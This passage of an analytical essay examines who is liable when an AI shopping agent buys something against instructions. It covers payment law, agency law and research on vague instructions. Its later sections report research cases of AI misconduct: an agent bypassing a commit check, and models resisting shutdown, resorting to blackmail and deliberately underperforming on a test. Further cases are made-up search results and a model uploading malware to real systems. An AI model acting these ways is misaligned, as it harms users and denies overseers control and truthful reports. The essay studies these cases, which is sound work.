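The shirt user would have a somewhat better chance with a credit card. Under Regulation Z, set out in the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. State or other applicable law determines whether there was authority. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, and for nothing if the person ordered online using only the details printed on the card.

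Adding apparent authority makes it easier for the bank to hold the cardholder liable. As in Regulation E, the comments make a cardholder liable if they give someone their card to make purchases and that person exceeds their authority. But the exclusion in Regulation E applies whenever the consumer gave the person the access device, while the comment in Regulation Z applies if the cardholder also "grants authority to make credit transactions". This small difference could matter for the shirt, because a user who saved a card for earlier purchases has probably granted that authority, but one who only ever asked the agent to search can argue that they haven't.

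A cardholder who benefited also can't claim unauthorised use, and keeping the shirt would presumably count as a benefit. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user. The cardholder couldn't claim unauthorised use, even though somebody other than the secondary user may have made the charges.

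Regulation Z is more helpful to victims of manipulation. It counts a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A stranger whose hidden text made the agent buy a shirt has arguably initiated the transaction through fraud, even without having the card.

A bank that wants to hold the cardholder liable must conduct a reasonable investigation. The comments suggest comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, checking where the goods went, and asking what the cardholder knows about the person who used the card. They also allow the bank to request documents, which could include the provider's log. But a bank willing to absorb the loss doesn't have to investigate.

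The user can also dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that this gives consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase, but the merchant bears the loss in practice. The right to dispute also gives users who simply dislike the goods a reason to claim that they refused to accept them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells consumers that credit cards have stronger legal protections than debit cards.

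Companies that send wire transfers get less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, Goodwin explains, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. An agent with the company's credentials could pass the procedure and send an unwanted $40,000 payment.

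### Contracts made by electronic agents

Whether the user owes the shop money also depends on whether the two have a contract. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate actions or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Under the act, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The user therefore can't escape the order merely because no human approved it.

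Section 9 of the act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the official comments, a person's acts include orders that their computer issues within programmed parameters. The shirt order came from the user's agent but went outside the parameters the user set, so the user could argue that it wasn't their act. The shop would answer that the user chose the tool and is responsible for what it does.

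Section 10 lets an individual avoid a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and had no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. This would cover a shopper who typed 10 shirts instead of one on a website with no confirmation page. It fits the agent's order badly, because the user's own agent made the error, not the user, and the shop may well have shown the agent a confirmation page. The user could still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, but that is usually harder when the other party had no reason to notice anything wrong.

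### Consent to payments in the UK and EU

Under *Rights and Obligations in Relation to the Provision of Payment Services*, part of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give that consent in the form and by the procedure they agreed with their bank or other payment company. The regulations implement parts of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, according to their *Explanatory Note*.

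This looks better for the shirt user than Regulation E. They didn't consent to this payment, and giving an agent a card does not obviously amount to consenting to a series of payments. But if the agreed procedure only requires a stored credential, the agent can complete it without the user, and the bank may see a payment that followed the procedure exactly. The rule as worded requires actual consent as well as the agreed form, so the user has a real argument that the payment was unauthorised. Requiring the user's fingerprint for every payment should prevent the problem, but it would also make the agent much less useful.

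It isn't clear how regulators would resolve this. The trade publication Payment Expert (2026) reported that the consent rule was designed for humans making deliberate decisions, and that existing provisions for standing payments offer only a partial framework for agents. In March, Payment Expert reported that the Financial Conduct Authority had for the first time named agentic payments as a live question in a formal priorities document. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Treasury has since called a "trust framework" for these payments a high priority.

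The EU is replacing its payment services rules. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 22 April. PwC Legal lists a refund right for victims of impersonation fraud among the changes. That right may not cover a customer whose AI agent is fooled by someone impersonating a bank, if it requires the fraudster to deceive the customer personally.

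### Blaming the agent

None of these rules lets a company escape responsibility by blaming its software. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes this explicit for harm caused by AI. According to PYMNTS, it prevents anyone sued over an AI system they built, adapted or used from blaming the system for the harm. In a lawsuit over the shirt, the provider couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the law removes only this defence, and doesn't determine whether the developer, the provider or the user should pay. A user who says "I never authorised that" is disputing what they allowed the agent to do, which is a different argument from blaming the system.

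A federal appeals court took a similar view of agents in a case about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon told Perplexity that the agent wasn't allowed on its site, and sued when Perplexity got around its blocks. In March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent because the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected that ruling in the summer, holding that under the Act a person does the "accessing", not the agentic tool. Techdirt notes that it is difficult to work out which person that is.

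The ruling is about access to a website, so it doesn't determine whether a user authorised a purchase. But it supports treating an agent as something people use rather than as a separate actor that can take the blame. This approach has a gap when the law requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, current law might hold nobody liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports this warning and two proposals in Congress to make developers liable in more cases.

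### Who should bear the loss

The strongest reason to charge the principal is that they chose to delegate. They decided which agent to use and what access to give it, and they know better than anyone what they wanted. If they never had to pay for an agent's mistakes, they would have less reason to give careful instructions, and dishonest principals could get free goods by blaming the agent.

But choosing an AI agent is quite different from choosing a trusted relative to carry your card, because most users can't examine how a model will interpret their words. The user in the shirt example took the obvious precaution of telling the agent not to buy. Users also can't easily pass the loss on to the provider. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against providers, partly because of legal costs and arbitration clauses that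 stop them suing as a group.

Others would hold the provider liable. According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that when an agent goes beyond what its user told it to do, the company that provides the AI should pay for the loss. The attorney was speaking at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued more broadly that AI's creators should be liable for what they build. The provider can improve the agent, add an approval step, and keep the instruction as evidence. It can also spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers, which a single user can't do.

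Instructions are never complete. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck their bags. The ticket meets every condition the user gave, but the user could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition too. If providers had to pay for every unstated preference, they would be compensating users who merely regretted the result. The enforcement attorney's rule avoids this only if someone can establish what the instructions were and whether the agent exceeded them.

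The case for making the merchant bear the loss is mainly practical. The merchant can often take the goods back and resell them, so a refund may cost it less than keeping an unwanted shirt would cost the user. Merchants also choose whether to accept orders from agents, and could demand better proof of authorisation if they had to bear the loss from unauthorised orders.

On the other hand, the shop filled an order that looked valid and never saw the ban. Large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk to the company behind the agent, but Goodwin expects smaller ones to lack the bargaining power. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that merchants who can't reliably prove authorisation will use their existing fraud controls to block agents, which would also block orders that users wanted.

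The provider seems the right party to pay for the shirt, because it had a clear instruction and could have stopped the agent from checking out. The case for making it pay is weaker for the one-hour connection, and weaker still when a user left every detail to the agent and then disliked the result.

US authorities haven't agreed on how to regulate agentic AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction. New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, wants to keep long-standing consumer protections as people use more AI, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026).

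### What a finding of authority leaves open

Suppose the user had saved their card with the provider and allowed the agent to buy things before. The two US card rules would probably then work as follows:

| Explanation for the shirt order | Debit card (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | User pays | User pays, unless they can dispute the shirt as not accepted |
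| Misalignment | User pays | User pays, unless they can dispute the shirt as not accepted |
| Manipulation | User probably pays | User has a good argument that the order was fraudulent |
| Regret, mistaken memory or false denial | User pays | User pays, unless they can dispute the shirt as not accepted |

Only manipulation clearly changes the legal result, and only for a credit card. In the other cases, the bank can reach the correct result by knowing that the user gave the provider their card and let the agent shop, without knowing whether the agent misunderstood the ban, ignored it, or never received one. A letter telling the user that the order was "authorised" can therefore be right about who owes the $30, even if the user told the agent not to buy and nobody knows why it bought anyway.

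## Misreading: instructions that allow more than one action

An agent may buy something its principal didn't want because the instruction could mean more than one thing. For example, a user who buys the same coffee every month tells their agent to "reorder the usual". The bag has cost $18 all year, but today it costs $36, and the agent buys it anyway. When the user sees the charge, they say they never authorised it.

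### Three senses of "authorised"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between AI systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences or interests. In the coffee dispute, following the instructions, the intentions or the interests would each lead to a different action.

The user's words permit the $36 order, because they asked for the usual coffee and didn't mention a price. But they probably meant an $18 bag and would have wanted the agent to check before paying double. If another roaster sold an almost identical coffee for $17, buying that one would serve the user's interests better, but they could fairly complain that they had asked for the usual.

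A user who denies authorising an action can be right that they didn't mean to allow it, even if the wording of their instruction did. Their interests are the weakest basis for saying they authorised it, since an action can benefit someone who never agreed to it.

The user may also not have meant anything in particular about the price. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans which people usually leave partly blank and fill in later. If the user never considered whether they would pay $36, there is no earlier intention about it for an investigator to find. The user may still give a sincere answer afterwards, but they might have formed it when they saw the charge.

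Their purchase history doesn't settle this either. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and that behaviour is informative only about choices people have actually faced. Someone who would pay $50 for the coffee and someone who would stop at $20 could both have bought it twelve times at $18.

### What a reasonable delegate would have understood

US agency law avoids some of this difficulty because the Restatement's rule on actual authority depends on what the delegate reasonably believes. Section 2.01, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), requires the delegate to hold that belief when they act and to base it on what the principal has expressed to them.

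Under Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a delegate's interpretation of an instruction is reasonable if it matches what the delegate knows the principal means. If the delegate doesn't know what the principal means, the interpretation is reasonable if a reasonable person in the delegate's position would read the instruction the same way in context, including any circumstances the delegate has notice of.

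In the coffee case, "buy another bag" was a natural reading when the user typed the instruction, but by checkout the agent could see that the price was $36. The rule's test is what the agent should have understood at checkout.

An instruction can also authorise only part of a transaction. In an Open Casebook exercise, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign a purchase contract, but not one that sends Paul's unrelated claims over school bullying to arbitration. Similarly, an AI agent that signs the user up for a monthly subscription to buy one bag of coffee may have had authority to buy the bag but not to take out the subscription.

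Courts have dealt with instructions that made sense until circumstances changed. In the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), a divorced father had told the escrow company handling payments from a property sale to send his share of each $200 monthly payment to his ex-wife as child support. The buyers then paid off the remaining $9,749.31, about four years of payments, at once, and the company sent her his share without asking him. The court held that the company should have asked. It relied on the previous edition of the Restatement, under which a delegate who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act until they have checked. A $36 bag of coffee raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

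The result is different if the delegate's reading was reasonable and they had no reason to notice another. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) wrote that the principal must bear a loss caused by a reasonable interpretation they didn't intend.

### How much context the agent had

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context don't determine a single sequence of actions. "Reorder the usual" can therefore be clear to one agent and ambiguous to another, depending on the context available to each.

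Suppose the agent has access to the name of the last coffee the user bought but not its price. A human assistant who had worked for the user for a year would immediately notice that the price had gone up, but the agent had no notice of the increase. It is fairer to compare the agent with a human assistant on their first day, who would know that they didn't know the usual price and would probably ask. The agent likewise has notice that it lacks this context. If an adjudicator found the order reasonable just because the agent had no notice of the increase, a provider could make its agent's mistakes look more reasonable by giving it less information.

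Now suppose the agent has access to years of the user's messages. OpenAI is encouraging its models to use such context more. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) argues that models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform that understanding.

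The user might have told a friend 14 months ago that they would never pay more than $25 for coffee. A human assistant might have forgotten this, but the provider still has the message. Whether the agent had notice of it depends on how the provider's software works. If the software searches the archive and adds only a few messages to the context, the agent may never have received this one. If so, it would be inaccurate to treat the agent as if it knew about the message. The provider's search missed it, which is a reason to make the provider pay. The adjudicator needs to know which messages the software retrieved before the order, which the archive alone won't show.

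A long message history also leaves more room for argument. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about always-present assistants, Ferreira (2026) notes that such an agent can only estimate its principal's condition, not observe it directly. Over years of messages, a principal may have refused to pay over $25 in one and written in another that good coffee is worth any price. After a dispute, each side can look for the message that supports its case.

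### What agents do with vague instructions

In experiments, agents often guess what an instruction means in cases where the law would expect a human delegate to ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. Each instruction had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without asking for confirmation.

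Depending on the combination, the agents overstepped, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required, in 27% to 46% of all runs and 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted. Vague targets caused most of the overstepping. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the runs where agents acted were correct and stayed within bounds. That fell to 9% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit. "The usual" could be just as ambiguous if the user regularly buys three different coffees.

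The potential damage made almost no difference, with 42% of these runs correct when a mistake would stay contained and 43% when it could spread. People are usually more careful when the stakes are high, so when an employee deletes a live database, investigators may infer that it was deliberate. That inference is much weaker for agents like these, which guessed almost as readily when a mistake would be serious. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a staging environment (a copy used for testing) deleted the production database and its backups.

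The benchmark counts only one action per task as correct, so it may sometimes treat a defensible choice as overstepping. The models tested, which include Claude Haiku 4.5, are not among the strongest available today.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. It took 48 tasks and made the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing, then ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

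| Instruction | Task completed | Constraints respected | Estimated gain in success from the questions agents asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 3.1 points |
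| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 3.2 points |

When the researchers deliberately withheld the constraints, agents completed as many tasks as before but almost always violated the constraints. The 4.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because agents were judged by constraints they hadn't been given and had tools that could violate them. A careful person might also have violated some of the constraints, but the study had no human comparison. The 46.6% figure for ambiguous constraints is fairer. The user's price limit for coffee is an unstated constraint, so these results suggest that an agent would often complete the order without mentioning the price.

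When instructions were incomplete, agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, while agents in the fourth asked in 26.6%. Ji and colleagues found a wider range, from 1.7% to 44.5%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software but only 11% in OpenCode. An agent's failure to ask is therefore poor evidence that it found the instruction clear, because the software around it may have discouraged questions.

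Developers have tried to get agents to ask at the right times. In guidance since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions as appropriate. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), one obstacle is that developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting isn't enough to fix this. Their prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In *LHAW* (2026), which let agents question a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs.

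Asking the user questions seems to add little computation. Huang and colleagues estimated the amount by replacing each run that included a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. Questions added about 17,800 tokens (the units of text a model processes) to an average of 119,500 when the goal was missing. They saved 7,700 when the context was ambiguous, perhaps because the agent had less searching to do. These estimates assume that the user's answer supplies everything the agent needs.

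The bigger drawback of permission prompts is probably the attention they take from the user. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people using Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those requests are presumably fine, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading closely. If the coffee buyer approved the $36 price by reflex, their approval would be good evidence of what they permitted in words but weaker evidence of what they meant.

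An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, classifies this separately from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing the ambiguity. An agent that writes "assuming the new price is fine" before ordering leaves a record of how it interpreted the instruction. The record also shows that it noticed another reading, so under the rule in *Gardenhire* it should have asked.

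### When a policy comes from a vague instruction

A provider can try to block actions that an instruction doesn't call for. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system that does this with a separate model. Before the agent starts, this model reads the user's instruction and the documentation for the agent's tools, then writes a policy specifying which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. The system checks every call against that policy. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the list of transactions first and then pay only a sender and amount that appear on it.

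This should help with the shirt, because a policy written from "find a shirt but don't buy it" shouldn't permit a purchase. It would help much less with the coffee, because the $36 order will pass unless the policy-writing model guesses a price limit. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague prompt produces a wide policy that might permit harmful calls. A policy would also permit an action the user requested by mistake, such as deleting the wrong file, so catching that error requires a separate confirmation step. A log showing that the order complied with the policy therefore doesn't establish that the user meant to allow it.

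The policy is still useful evidence, because a model wrote it before the order and without reading any web pages or emails that might have contained planted text. It records how the model interpreted the instruction before anyone had a reason to argue about it. But this is only one interpretation, and the model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Asking fresh readers

An adjudicator could get more interpretations by giving the original instruction and context to 20 people or models with no connection to the case. In the coffee case, each reader would see the words "reorder the usual", the order history and the $36 price, then decide whether an assistant may place the order without checking first. They shouldn't see what the agent did or what the user later said about it.

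Suppose 7 of the 20 readers think the instruction permits the order. That makes a misreading plausible, although with such a small sample the true share of such readers could be from about 15% to 59% at 95% confidence. The 35% is not the probability that the agent misread the instruction, because an agent that knew the user would object could have placed the same order. The adjudicator needs other tests to rule that out.

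A split result supports misreading as an explanation, but it also weakens the claim that the agent had authority, because a careful delegate should have asked about an instruction that divides readers this evenly.

If a share *p* of all possible readers would say the instruction permits the action, the chance that 20 random readers all say it doesn't, as one would expect for the shirt, is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 14%, so 20 such answers can't rule out a lower true rate at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% would take about 60 readers, and above 1% about 300. Even rare misreadings matter, because adjudicators mostly see the orders that went wrong, and an agent that misreads one instruction in a hundred could still cause a large share of the disputes.

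People are better judges of whether a reading was reasonable, since the legal standard refers to a reasonable person. An adjudicator who wants to know whether a particular model tends to misread an instruction would do better to run that model several times, because its results can vary between attempts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with incomplete instructions, DeepSeek's Flash model succeeded at least once in three attempts in 40% of cases, but all three times in only 11%.

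The test has serious flaws. Readers will probably guess that there is a dispute, since an ordinary coffee order would not need 20 readers, and they may look for something wrong with it. The adjudicator can reduce this problem by mixing the disputed instruction with undisputed ones, including the same request with the price still at $18. If several readers also reject the $18 order, they are being too suspicious.

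Models can also share blind spots. When Huang and colleagues left out the constraints, none of their 20 combinations of model and harness completed any task without breaking a rule. So even when many models agree, they may all have missed the same thing, and running one model many times shows only how that model interprets the instruction.

The saved context may be incomplete. Readers may approve an order that the user had clearly ruled out if a message saying "only if it's under $25" is missing, or reject one that the user had allowed if "I don't care what it costs" is missing. The adjudicator should ask the provider for the full context as it stood just before the order, not only the chat that the user sees. But the provider has a reason to leave things out, because it may have to pay if the readers decide against its agent.

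## Misalignment: agents that act knowing the principal would object

Even if 20 readers all take "don't buy it" as a ban, their agreement doesn't show whether the agent bought the shirt by mistake or knowing that the user would object. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the work of telling mistakes from misalignment "model forensics".

Knowingly breaking a rule is misalignment only if the agent expects the user to object. Suppose an agent orders a shirt against the user's instructions. If it reasoned that the sale ends tonight and the user would be glad to have the shirt, it made a mistake, though a presumptuous one, because it expected the user to approve. If it reasoned that the user would be annoyed but that ordering would finish the task, the purchase was misalignment.

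The user's denial is true whether the agent misunderstood the instructions or knowingly overrode them, and the difference doesn't settle who should pay for the shirt. It matters most to the provider, because clearer instructions won't do much to stop an agent that overrides instructions it has understood.

### What "knew" can mean for a model

An investigator who writes that an agent "knew" the user would object could mean several things:

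- Before placing the order, the agent wrote in its reasoning text that the user had forbidden it.
- The agent would have answered correctly if someone had paused it and asked.
- The agent's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, encoded the user's objection.
- The agent behaved as if it knew, for example by hiding the receipt.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, drawing on the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, warns that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and not at another. One part of its network may even drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of that action.

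The post avoids this problem by treating motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On that view, "the agent knew the user would object" is a short way to predict what the agent would do, for instance that it would buy less often if the user were watching. If assuming the agent didn't know predicts its behaviour just as well, there is no reason to claim that it knew.

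This makes the claim testable, which is a big advantage. But it describes a pattern, while a dispute is usually about one order. An agent that normally respects bans could still have knowingly broken one in the disputed case.

### Testing an explanation by rerunning the agent

*Model Incrimination* uses a two-step procedure. Investigators read the reasoning text for possible explanations, then change the prompt or environment to test them.

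Suppose the reasoning text before the shirt order covers sizes and delivery but never mentions the ban. The agent may have lost track of the ban, which the user typed much earlier, or it may have put the task ahead of the user's wishes. To test this, the investigator runs the agent many times from the same saved point, with and without the ban repeated just before checkout, and compares how often it buys. If the agent had lost track of the ban, repeating it should stop the orders. If the agent was putting the task first, many of the orders should continue.

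As with the panel of readers, a small sample gives only a rough estimate. An agent that buys nothing in 30 reruns could still have a true purchase rate of nearly 10%. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of the procedure that samples 30 responses for each version of a prompt and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour, which is enough to detect large effects but not subtle ones.

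Reruns also can't recover the original decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports that earlier work on agents identified randomness in model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. If the agent buys the shirt in 40% of ordinary reruns and 2% of reruns with the ban repeated, the position of the ban clearly affects its behaviour. The ban's position very probably contributed to the disputed order too, but reruns can't confirm that.

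Changing the prompt can also have side effects. Repeating the ban, for instance, might make the model treat the task as a test. One cause can also hide the effect of another, as happened in *Why did my model do that?*, a 2026 forum post about several such investigations. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding pitch for a company whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi often added a warning for the investors. At first, changing the country to Sweden lowered the share of runs with a warning only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed most of the other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

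Because nobody has the true answer to check against, *Model Incrimination* relies on several independent experiments pointing the same way.

### A coding agent that avoided work

Experiments on Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, show how far the procedure can get. Researchers asked the model to add a marker file to a software library, set up a check that blocks any commit (a saved set of changes) while the code contains type errors, and commit its work. The library already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate the prompt by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

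Kimi's reasoning text suggested a motive. It often described fixing the errors as a lot of work, and it sometimes rationalised Kimi's own approach as "more proper than the user's".

The researchers first tested whether Kimi was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should use fewer workarounds when there was less to fix, and its workaround rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If it thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that answer when they asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

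They then tested whether Kimi knew the developer would disapprove, reasoning that an agent that knew would try to hide the workaround. They let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. They expected a misaligned agent to choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honestly fixing the errors, but they never saw this pattern.

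*If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but accepts that this could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the test, been confused by the choice, or been unwilling to cover anything up.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the test, because an agent can know that someone will object without hiding what it did. An employee can skip a tedious safety check, know the boss would mind, and still admit it when asked. Kimi's remark that its approach was more proper than the user's also suggests it had noticed a difference between the two. The null result is therefore decent evidence that Kimi wasn't concealing its workarounds, but much weaker evidence about what it knew.

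The finding about laziness doesn't carry over to every model either. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* used a version of the same task with Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a model that doesn't produce reasoning text, and ran it 100 times at each of three error counts:

| Type errors | Committed with a workaround | Committed honestly | Quit without committing | Quit without editing any code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
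| 10 | 25 | 15 | 58 | 1 |
| 51 | 33 | 0 | 64 | 50 |
| 258 | 22 | 0 | 76 | 71 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it, and a few runs fit no category. With more errors, Qwen gave up sooner but didn't detectably cheat more, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points. Still, an adjudicator shouldn't assume that a good explanation for one model's shortcuts applies to another's.

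### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases where concerning behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one apparent case of self-preservation, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. But the models also had instructions to finish the problems, and they stopped interfering once researchers told them that the shutdown instruction took priority.

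In a fictional scenario where it faced deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed one instruction from the prompt that told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Separate research found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning text had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

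The shutdown result is more reassuring than the blackmail result. Two instructions conflicted in the shutdown experiment, whereas telling a model to think about its goals is very different from telling it to blackmail someone. A blackmail rate of 18% is also still high. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on these original blackmail tests, so the figures describe an older model.

Some of the benign explanations would be hard to guess from human behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. The model had treated the material as an attack and ignored it, as it had been trained to do with hostile text, but the result looked like a cover-up for the company.

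In a separate coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking copied answers from a test set into its work when it was supposed to find a general method. It stopped when the software required it to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the copying to poor judgement. That may be right, but an agent that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself, so this experiment alone doesn't settle whether the model knew.

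### When "just confused" is too easy an answer

The replies to *Why did my model do that?* contain a strong objection to such explanations. The post included an experiment in which models read that scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would stop their developers from deploying them. Some then deliberately got answers wrong. DeepSeek R1 seemed to think its user wanted a low score. Edits meant to clear up this confusion cut its deliberate underperformance from 60.5% to 4.2%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

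A commenter who knew the o3 case in detail replied that other experiments gave good evidence that o3 was trying to get itself deployed, which confusion doesn't explain. The commenter would bet that investigators can almost always find some combination of edits that makes bad behaviour disappear, and then call the model confused. Models also often reason their way into believing that the user wanted the bad action. Seeming confused is therefore an effective strategy for a misaligned model, especially if investigators readily accept that excuse.

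The researchers replied that their edits targeted only the confusion, and that they had ruled out simply telling the model not to underperform. They had also developed the edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged. But they conceded that the o3 result could mislead people and that they should have discussed the earlier evidence.

The objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to a dispute than to a research project, because a provider would much rather tell a customer that its agent was confused than that the agent knowingly overrode them. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that people will under-react by default while a model's motive is ambiguous. An adjudicator should therefore ask for positive evidence of confusion rather than infer it from a failure to prove misalignment. A confused agent should misread the instruction even when the misreading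 doesn't help it finish the task. It should also stop misreading it after several differently worded clarifications, including ones that don't hint at what a good answer would be.

Tests can fail to find misalignment for other reasons too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested three Claude models for attempts to sabotage safety research. Its paper *Investigating models for misalignment* reports no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help. When asked, the models could reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary work. The institute adds that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this.

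### Reasoning text as evidence

A model's reasoning text is the best source of hypotheses about why it acted, but it may not be a reliable account of what the model believed. Anthropic treated it as one in July 2026, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Because the models kept referring to a simulation in their reasoning, Anthropic reported that they appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were part of the simulation.

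Anthropic later withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to get into a security vendor's database.

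Investigators showed the output of each step to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgement for about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but in context it explained the evidence away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

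They also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it carried on with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs regardless. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

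If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it thought they were fake, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. It didn't attack less until the evidence that the systems were real was unmistakable, which counts heavily against an innocent mistake. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness and calls both misalignment, which is a broader use of the word than acting despite knowing the principal would object.

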